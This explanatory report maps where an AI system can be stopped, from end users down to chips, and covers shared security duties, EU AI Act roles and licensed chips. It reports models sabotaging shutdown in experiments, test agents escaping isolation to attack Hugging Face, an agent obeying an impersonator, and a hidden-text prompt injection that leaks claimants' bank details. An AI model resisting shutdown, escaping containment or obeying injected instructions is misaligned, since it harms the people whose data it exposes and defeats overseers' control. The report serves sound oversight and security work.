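# Control points in the AI stack: who can stop an AI system, and at which layer

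## What the layers of an AI system are and what stopping one means

An artificial intelligence (AI) service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, depends on several organisations. One company designs the chips, another owns the data centre, a third trained the model, and a fourth wrote the product people use. Engineers and policy writers usually sort these parts into layers. The infrastructure layer consists of chips, data centres, networks and electricity. The data layer consists of the material a model is trained on and the live files and databases it draws on in use. The remaining layers are the model, the application that uses it, and the end user, who is the person using the finished product.

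*The AI Tech Stack*, by Walden and Lynch, also divides the stack into five layers, but it leaves out the end-user layer and adds one for governance, meaning the rules and protocols that surround the others. Its publisher, the Paladin Global Institute, belongs to an investment firm, Paladin Capital Group. Governance matters a great deal to stopping an AI system, but a rule takes effect only when someone who controls another layer acts on it.

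A control point is a place in the AI supply chain where an identifiable party can refuse, limit or end an activity. The word "chain" is a simplification, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which upstream organisations supply what downstream ones need. One firm often fills several roles in it. A cloud company, for example, may also train models and distribute applications. The paper's map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, though it misses private deals and is densest around the large model companies. When an upstream organisation refuses to supply something, the refusal can affect every organisation that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and a firm that works at several layers has several ways to refuse.

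A developer is the company that trains a model. Training produces weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce an output is called inference. A compute provider owns or rents out the data centres and chips used for this. A deployer is an organisation that builds a model into its own product or work. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a deployer under the Act is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the firm that supplies the system is its "provider".

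### One request, from the keyboard to the chip

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks the company's assistant to summarise a claim and email the summary to the customer. The employee, who is the end user here, can decline to use the assistant, and the employer can close the employee's account. The request goes first to the assistant's own program, called the harness. The harness takes in the request, adds standing instructions and the conversation history, calls the model, operates any tools and returns the answer (Chris and Rich, 2026, *AI Invariants Part 1*).

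The insurer is the deployer and can switch this program off. If the assistant came inside a larger software package, the vendor may also be able to switch it off. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer would do it in that case. Their contract may or may not settle this. The program must also read the claim file, so whoever administers the claims database has a control point at the data layer.

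Many commercial models stay on the developer's servers, and outside programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests in and answers out. The assistant presents a key that identifies the insurer's account. The developer can reject the key or cap the number of requests. It can also add a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. Chris and Rich do not accept a classifier as a control that always works, because a model can treat the same input differently on different occasions. A check on the account is ordinary software and behaves the same way each time. When the subject is stopping a system, it makes more sense to group the API with the model, because the developer usually decides who gets access, although Walden and Lynch place APIs in the application layer.

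Who can stop a model depends on who runs it. A developer that hosts its own model can take it out of service for everybody. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company can also refuse service. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. If an insurer runs one on its own machines, the developer has no control point left. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* similarly states that disconnecting a customer from a remote data centre is simple, whereas shutting down software on the customer's premises requires remote access that the customer has not disabled.

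The model runs on servers, and a compute provider that rents them out can suspend the customer's account. The servers contain chips, which their maker could have refused to sell and whose export a government can restrict. However, Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that export controls govern who acquires a chip, not what it does afterwards. Engineers have proposed chips that would need periodic permission to keep running. A blunter option is to cut the power, which the data-centre operator or the electricity utility can do.

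The answer then travels back up the stack. It contains a summary and a request to send an email, but nothing has reached the customer yet. Perez stresses that a model only emits output, which becomes an action when the program that holds the email account carries it out. This distinction matters most with an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and credentials, with little supervision. Ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program whatever the agent's model produces, but they can't recall an email that the customer has already received.

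### From throttling to a full halt

The usual term in public debate is "kill switch", a means of ending a system's operation quickly. Most of the ways to refuse the insurer's request along its path are milder. Throttling limits a system's requests, computing power or permissions without ending its operation. A developer can also disable a single capability. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests that touched cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model and let the rest through. A developer can also suspend one customer, withdraw one version of a model, or halt everything.

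The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the developers it covers to keep the ability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office describes a graduated response that ranges from throttling to complete shutdown.

A party can take a narrow measure only if it can tell its target apart from everyone else. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. UK customers lost access without warning, according to Mondaq.

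Completely stopping one layer may still leave the activity running. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that a harness which loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another's. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere, so he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is too strong for the insurer's assistant, which cannot use the claims database or the mailbox without its credentials, whichever model it calls. The insurer can revoke those credentials in minutes. Nguyen's conclusion is more convincing when an agent's operator wants it to keep running, or when nobody can find the operator. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that deployers should be able to halt their own agents at once, if necessary by restricting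 network access and communication with the model's infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Stopping a system quickly can also cause harm. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where a sudden loss of power can trigger the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Their goal is a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depended on it cause no further harm. An agent that stops halfway leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems have already received, and someone has to deal with each of them. Cutting the electricity may also destroy the logs that investigators would need to reconstruct what happened.

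### Ability, authority and the escalator button

Authority to stop an AI system is the legal or contractual right to order a stop or carry one out, and it may belong to someone other than whoever is able to stop the system. Perez separates authority from ability by asking four questions about any system: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence or signal is enough to justify a stop (epistemic triggers, or simply triggers), and whose knowledge counts in the decision (epistemic standing).

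His simple case is the red button beside an escalator. It halts the whole machine at once, usually safely. Anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view, and recognising it takes no expertise. The stop can still fail. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, but they do show that a working button and permission to press it are not enough. People can also misuse the buttons. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising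 its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

All four answers are worse for an AI service. No single control stops the whole system. Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent (the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply), but a halt at any one of them can leave work running elsewhere or effects that persist. Different parties control these sites, and those with the authority to order a halt are not always those able to carry it out. In June 2026 the government claimed that authority but could not carry out a halt itself. Anthropic, which could, disputed the order, though it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

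A bystander also cannot see that a model is dangerous in the way a rider can see that a man is trapped. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capability. The fourth question is whose judgement should have prevailed, which Perez regards as the central issue in that dispute. Outside such disputes, a bank or hospital will often encounter a failure before the developer does, but it cannot inspect the model and has to rely on the developer's account of it.

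Unlike an escalator, an AI system can work against its own stop button. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He concedes that such tests are stylised and show only that the behaviour is possible. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. One large incident has now occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents they were.

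An agent can also fail by obeying too readily. In a case that Perez reports, a stranger adopted the owner's display name and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and give him administrator rights, and the agent did all three without checking who he was. A stop control that anyone can use is therefore a security hole in an agent. *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies have told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

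The cost of a stop often falls on people who had no part in the decision. Executives at security companies told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that business processes could fail overnight and that smaller firms, which tend to depend on the same few models, would be the most exposed. They sell protection and offered no measurements, but the June withdrawal makes the first half of the claim easy to believe. Regrouped under the five layers, with data and end users added, Perez's six sites give this picture:

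| Layer | Who holds the control | What that party can stop | What continues | Who suffers from the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Compute provider; data-centre operator or electricity utility; chip maker, mainly at the point of sale | Rented servers, or the power to a whole site | Copies of the model on other servers; emails, orders and payments that have already gone out | Every customer on the same machines, including those unconnected with the problem |
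| Data | Suppliers of training data; administrators of live files and databases | Material for future training; a live connection | The trained model, whose weights stay as they are; other data sources | The developer of the next version; staff who need the files |
| Model, with its API | Developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model; for open weights, each party that runs a copy | One capability, one customer, one version, or all inference on that party's servers | The agent's program, which may call another model; copies on other people's machines | Deployers and their users, in every country if the developer cannot separate them |
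| Application | Deployer; sometimes the software vendor | The program, its tools and its credentials | The model, for everyone else; any copy of the program elsewhere; completed actions | The deployer's staff and customers |
| End user | The user; the employer that manages the account | One person's session or account | The service for all other users; instructions that an agent has already issued | That user, and whoever was waiting for the work |

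## How security duties are divided between the companies in the chain

The companies behind an AI service usually divide security work using the shared responsibility model, which comes from cloud computing. When businesses began moving their software onto rented servers, nobody was sure whether the cloud company or its customer would answer for a breach. Both ended up responsible, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). Cloud companies took on security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, the hardware and the software that splits one machine among many customers. Customers kept security "in" the cloud, which covers their own data, accounts, settings and applications.

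Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the division of security duties between a cloud company and its customer depends on what the customer rents. A company with its own data centre secures everything itself. If it rents bare servers (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), the cloud company secures the building, the network hardware and the host machines. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the cloud company also looks after the operating system, while the customer writes and secures its own application. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer gets a finished program. In every case, the customer remains responsible for its data, its user accounts, its staff's devices and the settings it chooses.

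Language models complicate this division because instructions and data reach them as one piece of text, the prompt. An attacker can hide an instruction in what looks like data, which is called prompt injection. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), compares this to the older trick of slipping database commands into a web form. Prompt injection doesn't take much skill. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mentions a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

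### Where the frameworks disagree

Microsoft divides an AI application into a platform, an application and its usage, and says security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. CoSAI uses five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Microsoft's platform layer contains both the model and the servers that run it, which may belong to different companies. CoSAI puts them in separate layers, so different owners are responsible for weaknesses in the model and in the hosting.

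The frameworks differ most on prompt injection. Microsoft's training material lists it among the risks that the customer must address through input checks, access controls and monitoring, although the company's technical guidance also calls for filters at the platform and in the application. CoSAI spreads accountability across four parties. Google says a filter may come with the model service or be built into the application, and does not choose between them. Its list of risks identifies whether the model's creators or its consumers can reduce each one, but names both for tampering with a model during deployment.

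CoSAI and Microsoft also differ about who is accountable for data. When employees use outside chatbots such as ChatGPT, CoSAI makes the employer responsible for doing the work of data governance and the chatbot's provider accountable for the result. Microsoft says that a customer never delegates accountability for its data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its guidance by security measure rather than by company. It is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of "overlays". In the January outline for the volume on predictive AI, NIST (2026) addresses these controls to the "implementing organization", whether the model runs on that organisation's premises or with a third party. A hospital could use such a document to learn what protection it needs, but not which of its vendors must provide it. NIST planned to release public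 drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026. At the start of December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its latest document. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September.) The volumes on generative AI, agents and developers, which would matter most for an office assistant, are due later.

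NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, likewise sorts its advice by security outcome. It is voluntary, but regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for adequate security, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

### Four ways to obtain a model

A company that wants an AI assistant can buy a finished one, build its own on a model that it reaches by API, use a model that a cloud company hosts in the customer's account, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The frameworks do not use exactly these categories. Combining their assignments gives roughly the following division:

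| Who secures | Finished assistant | Model reached by API | Model in the customer's cloud account | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Vendor or its cloud company | Developer or its cloud company | Cloud company | Customer |
| Data | Customer decides what the assistant may read; vendor protects what it stores | Customer; developer protects what it receives | Customer; cloud company supplies encryption and storage | Customer |
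| Weights | Vendor, or the developer that supplies it | Developer | Cloud company guards the hosted copy; developer answers for how it made the model | Customer |
| Prompts | Vendor for standing instructions and retrieved files; customer for what its staff type | Customer, with some filtering by the developer | Customer; shared duty for retrieved files | Customer |
| Tool permissions | Vendor builds the connections; customer enables them | Customer | Customer, using the cloud company's access controls | Customer |
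| User accounts | Customer | Customer, including the API key | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft advises organisations to start with a finished assistant because it requires the least expertise. Microsoft sells such assistants, but the advice is sensible for a company without AI engineers. However, CoSAI warns that customers of finished products can see little of how the model behaves and must rely on the provider's safety systems.

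When a developer offers a model through an API, it keeps the weights and has to protect them from thieves, including attackers who send enough queries to reconstruct the model from its answers. Google recommends authentication and limits on the number of requests. The customer writes the application and so decides which actions the model's output can trigger.

A cloud service that hosts the model, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, adds another company between the developer and the customer. CoSAI treats these services as PaaS and has no separate column for a developer's own API, but in an incident the extra company may hold logs that neither the developer nor the customer can see. If the customer instead rents bare servers and loads the weights itself, it also becomes responsible for the filters, the monitoring and the software that runs the model. Microsoft's *AI security and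 Zero Trust* also leaves the security of the model, data and applications to the customer in this case.

A company that runs a model on its own machines has no supplier to share security duties with. If anyone can download the weights, the company does not need to keep them secret, but it has to verify where its copy came from, because a tampered copy could contain a hidden backdoor. If it trains the model further on private records, it has to keep the new weights secret, since models can memorise and repeat such material.

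CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own table is inconsistent with this. Most of the customer's entries for finished assistants are marked "shared", and for rented servers the application layer is both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". A company can still follow the rule by splitting each shared entry into smaller tasks and naming one owner for each, as CoSAI recommends, but the table does not include this breakdown.

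### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by legal role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks, must generally document it and give the firms that build on it the information they need. Article 55 also requires providers to adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure, but only if the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

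The EU AI Act sets further duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once these rules apply, Article 15 will require the system's provider to make it resistant to attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Article 26 will require the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls and in some cases suspend use.

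A company's role depends on how it obtained its assistant. An insurer that buys a finished assistant is only a deployer. If the insurer instead builds one on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name, it is also the system's provider.

Ansari cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act puts obligations on developers but leaves accountability for harm after deployment largely unresolved. Given Article 26, this is too harsh for high-risk systems, but it is fairer for other systems. An assistant that only summarises insurance claims and sends emails would probably not count as high-risk, in which case neither Article 15 nor Article 26 would cover it. EU data-protection law would still require the insurer to protect its customers' records.

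### A poisoned document

Suppose this insurer has built its claims assistant on a model in its cloud account. A claimant uploads a repair estimate with a line of white text on a white background. The line instructs any AI system reading the file to look up other claimants and include their bank details in its reply. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the claim and email the customer. The assistant's program retrieves the estimate and puts its text in the prompt, and the model treats the hidden line as an instruction. The model requests the other claimants' records, then asks to send an email containing them, and the program carries out both requests. CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a customer-facing chatbot exposes personal data from a connected database.

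Several parties could have made the leak less likely. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for how easily the model follows injected instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. Training cannot remove the problem, and Google compares the task to teaching people to resist every con artist. The cloud company is accountable for keeping customers' systems apart, which would not have helped here because the chatbot read only records that the insurer had let it read. The insurer had the most effective remedy, which was to restrict each request to the claim in question or require an employee to approve outgoing emails. Either measure works even when the model follows injected instructions. CoSAI divides responsibility for such controls between two roles, which separate departments fill at this insurer. The application's developer builds the access controls, and the deploying organisation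 classifies the data and decides what the chatbot may reach.

The insurer was also best placed to notice the leak, because its database log would show that a request about one claim had opened dozens of others. CoSAI wants agent logs to include every tool call with its details, as well as attempts to cross a boundary. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may see nothing, and the cloud company may see only an ordinary volume of traffic. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found gaps and open questions in the monitoring of AI systems after deployment. Participants at a later NIST workshop asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also pointed out that stored prompts and outputs may contain sensitive information. In this case, the log used to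 prove the leak would contain a second copy of the bank details.

The insurer can revoke the assistant's credentials in minutes, so ending the leak would be easier than finding it. The cloud company could also stop the assistant by suspending the insurer's account, but that would halt everything else the insurer runs there. The developer could not repair the model quickly, since Google estimates that a complex change takes weeks or months of retraining, with input and output filters as a temporary fix. CoSAI's sample plan gives an "incident commander" ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. The ten seconds begin when somebody notices the violation, and by then the assistant may have processed the estimate several times.

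Nobody clearly had the job of checking the estimate before the assistant read it. CoSAI makes the customer responsible for retrieved documents on rented infrastructure and the application's developer responsible for them in a finished product, but calls them "shared" on a platform like this one. None of the companies automatically leads an investigation across all of them. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices that do not fill this gap, because they cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so the leak would be primarily an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This classification is reasonable because an outsider did give the instruction, but it leaves the insurer with general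 procedures, which NIST plans to revise for AI but has set no deadline for revising.

### Liability without a switch

If security duties fall on whoever performs the task, then whoever controls a system should be responsible for it. In a case CoSAI recounts, an airline's chatbot promised a customer something that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian court made the airline pay him $812.02. The airline had control because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could have taken it down.

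ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, extends the idea to users and compares them to drivers, who are ultimately responsible for how they operate the car. The comparison does not fit the insurer's employee, who could not see the white text and had no chance to intervene before the email went out.

Developers of open-weight models can be responsible for models they cannot stop. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose open-weight model poses systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. CoSAI also holds the developer accountable for built-in safety instructions when a customer runs the model. But the customer can fine-tune the model, and Ansari finds that this removes its built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model may survive, but they belong to whoever runs the platform.

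A deployer can also be liable for problems it cannot fix. If a flaw in a vendor's finished assistant leaks an insurer's records, the insurer has to answer to its customers. It can stop using the product, but it cannot repair the flaw or stop the assistant for anyone else. A deployer can also be liable when a model is withdrawn. Depending on its contracts, a firm that had promised customers a service built on Fable 5 may have owed them compensation when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026, even though the firm had no way to restore it.

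CoSAI tries to assign responsibility to whoever has control as agents become more independent. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation remains accountable. When an agent carries out plans that people only approve or supervise, the application's developer becomes accountable for its behaviour. When an agent works largely alone, the company supplying the agent platform shares that accountability, and the deploying organisation is still accountable for the limits it sets.

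These assignments have no legal force by themselves. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts, and advises customers of fully autonomous agents to put the supplier's accountability in writing. If a company relies on its vendor to halt an assistant, the contract should also name a person at the vendor who can do so at any hour, and set a deadline for the vendor to hand over its logs.

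## Chips that can refuse to run

Export controls do not affect what a chip does after its sale, so a chip that a reseller in Malaysia passes on to a buyer in China works just as well there. A chip that needed periodic permission to run would give the infrastructure layer a control point that remains in the hardware, whoever owns it.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed controls of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a more detailed design for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

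### How a licensed chip would work

Petrie's design relies on a pair of matching keys. The authority that grants permission keeps a private key, which it uses to sign messages. The factory wires the public key into a secure circuit on the chip. The public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one. The process then has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. The allowance is a stored count of the operations the circuit may still perform.
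2. The circuit generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back. Each licence is worth a set amount of use.
4. The circuit checks the signature and confirms that the licence matches the number it sent. If so, it raises the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

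The fresh 128-bit number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips, each with 10,000 such circuits, requested licences twice a day for five years, the chance that the next number would repeat an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The authority stops a chip by declining to renew its licence rather than by sending an "off" signal, which a thief could block by keeping the chip offline or behind metal shielding. The chip keeps running until its allowance is gone, which is slow for an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop honest owners, but a smuggled chip would keep working for just as long. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, a data centre would need new licences for all its chips before resuming work, even if the old ones had days left.

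A single checking circuit would be an obvious target, so Petrie's design puts thousands of them, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block performs a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. Attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once, but to use an unlicensed chip they would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the parts those blocks control, and then repeat the work on every other chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI accelerator.

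Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this transistor budget tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add circuitry against attackers who measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check. Power measurement threatens Petrie's main design less than Ansari suggests, because the chip stores no secret, but a voltage disturbance could still make a block accept a bad licence. Even if protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 of them would need only 1.5% of the H100's transistors, so chip area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Petrie concedes that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

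Withholding a licence also stops everything on the chip, whether the user is a hospital or a smuggler, because a block counts operations and does not identify whose they are. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved jobs. Ansari describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND that would throttle a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

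### Proving what a chip is and where it is

A licensing authority would need to know which chip it was dealing with. It could use attestation, which is cryptographic proof from a chip or server of what hardware or software it is running. Nvidia already includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips.

A small program on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's configuration. The chip signs them with a certificate that depends on a key installed at manufacture. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with those of genuine, unaltered hardware and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

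Passing attestation shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not which model it is running or for whom. To prove that a training run had stayed below a legal limit, a developer would need attestation of the work itself, across thousands of chips. Ansari rates that as still requiring research.

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known sites. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. This gives a maximum distance:

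distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

Cable detours and processing time only make the chip appear farther away than it is, and its owner cannot remove delay to make it appear closer. Placing a decoy computer beside the landmark would not help the owner as long as the signing key stays inside the chip, because the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km in this example. That is still precise enough to show that a server in Singapore is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

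According to Transformer, the method has worked in a demonstration on H100 chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began to restrict such remote access in November 2026.

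### What works now and what exists only on paper

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to a product. Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than tests, and some mechanisms have more than one rating because they come in easier and harder versions. The table gives the ratings most relevant to stopping a system.

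| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State in December 2026 | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable | In force | A sale, but not later use |
| Suspension of a cloud account | Currently deployable | In routine use | One customer's rented chips |
| Attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state | Ships for Nvidia's newest chips | Nothing by itself |
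| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Demonstrated; some commercial tracking uses network delay | Nothing by itself |
| On-chip counting of operations | Requires R&D | Chips have counters for debugging, which are easy to tamper with | Nothing until someone attaches a limit |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Published design | A whole chip |
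| Remote disablement through expiring licences | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Proposal | A whole chip, or most of its speed |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Speculative | Proposal | Large clusters, but not single chips |

Eight of the 20 mechanisms reach the top rating in at least one version, but none of them makes a chip refuse to run. They include billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls, all of which work from outside the chip.

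According to Ansari, Aarne and his co-authors estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls. The new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough, which would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began now. Chips sold without security blocks would keep working in the meantime, and nobody could add the blocks later. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that uses security hardware already present in chips. It would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component.

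Delay weakens the plan because it depends on a few manufacturers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the production of advanced chips, and a government that can influence them can decide what goes into almost every new accelerator. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry so that it no longer depends on these companies. Developers are also learning to train models with less computing power and on machines that are far apart. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, although it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest models.

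### The dispute over off-switches

Supporters of on-chip controls mainly want to enforce export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible, has few resources for tracing chips through foreign middlemen. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. By then, prosecutors may have nobody left to charge, but chips that need a valid licence to run would still stop working when it expired.

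Other supporters want to use such chips to verify treaties. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the others were complying. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher discuss an international "off switch" and ask whether it would need a new body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are among the least mature, but argues that they would not have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips but probably not thousands, and inspectors could check for tampering. A backdoor added at the factory would be more serious because it could affect an entire production run.

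Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that Nvidia's chips also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined users' confidence.

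At the time, China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. The episode supports the company's commercial argument, since suspicion of a remote switch was enough to involve a regulator in a large market.

Reber's argument is strongest against secret backdoors, but Petrie has published the design, so auditors could compare manufactured chips with it. A law could limit licensing to data-centre accelerators and exempt the chips in medical scanners. Reber also objects that a kill switch would be beyond the owner's control. This is true, but it is intentional, because the owner may be the smuggler.

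Securing the authority itself is harder. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how to prevent hackers, or an AI system that no longer serves its developers' aims, from using an off switch against other AI systems. In Petrie's design, a stolen signing key would let the thief keep chips running rather than disable them. The thief could sign unlimited licences, and any chip that relied on the key could run without the authority's permission. The authority could not replace the public key in chips already sold, because the factory wires it in.

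Chips would stop if somebody destroyed every copy of the private key, or took over the licensing service and withheld licences. A different design, in which chips obeyed a signed "off" command, would be open to the attack people fear. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties sign together. These make a disaster less likely, but Nvidia's complaint about a single point of failure remains partly valid, because the thousands of blocks only protect the licensing system from a chip's owner, and whoever controls the licences could still withhold them.

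For a country that imports its chips, the lawful key holder may be the most worrying one, because a foreign government could shut down the country's data centres by not renewing their licences. Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to remote disablement. The IAEA is only a partly reassuring precedent, since it inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off remotely.

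### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of course

US legislators have so far focused on locating chips rather than disabling them. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. It also allowed for later measures, including remote kill switches, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

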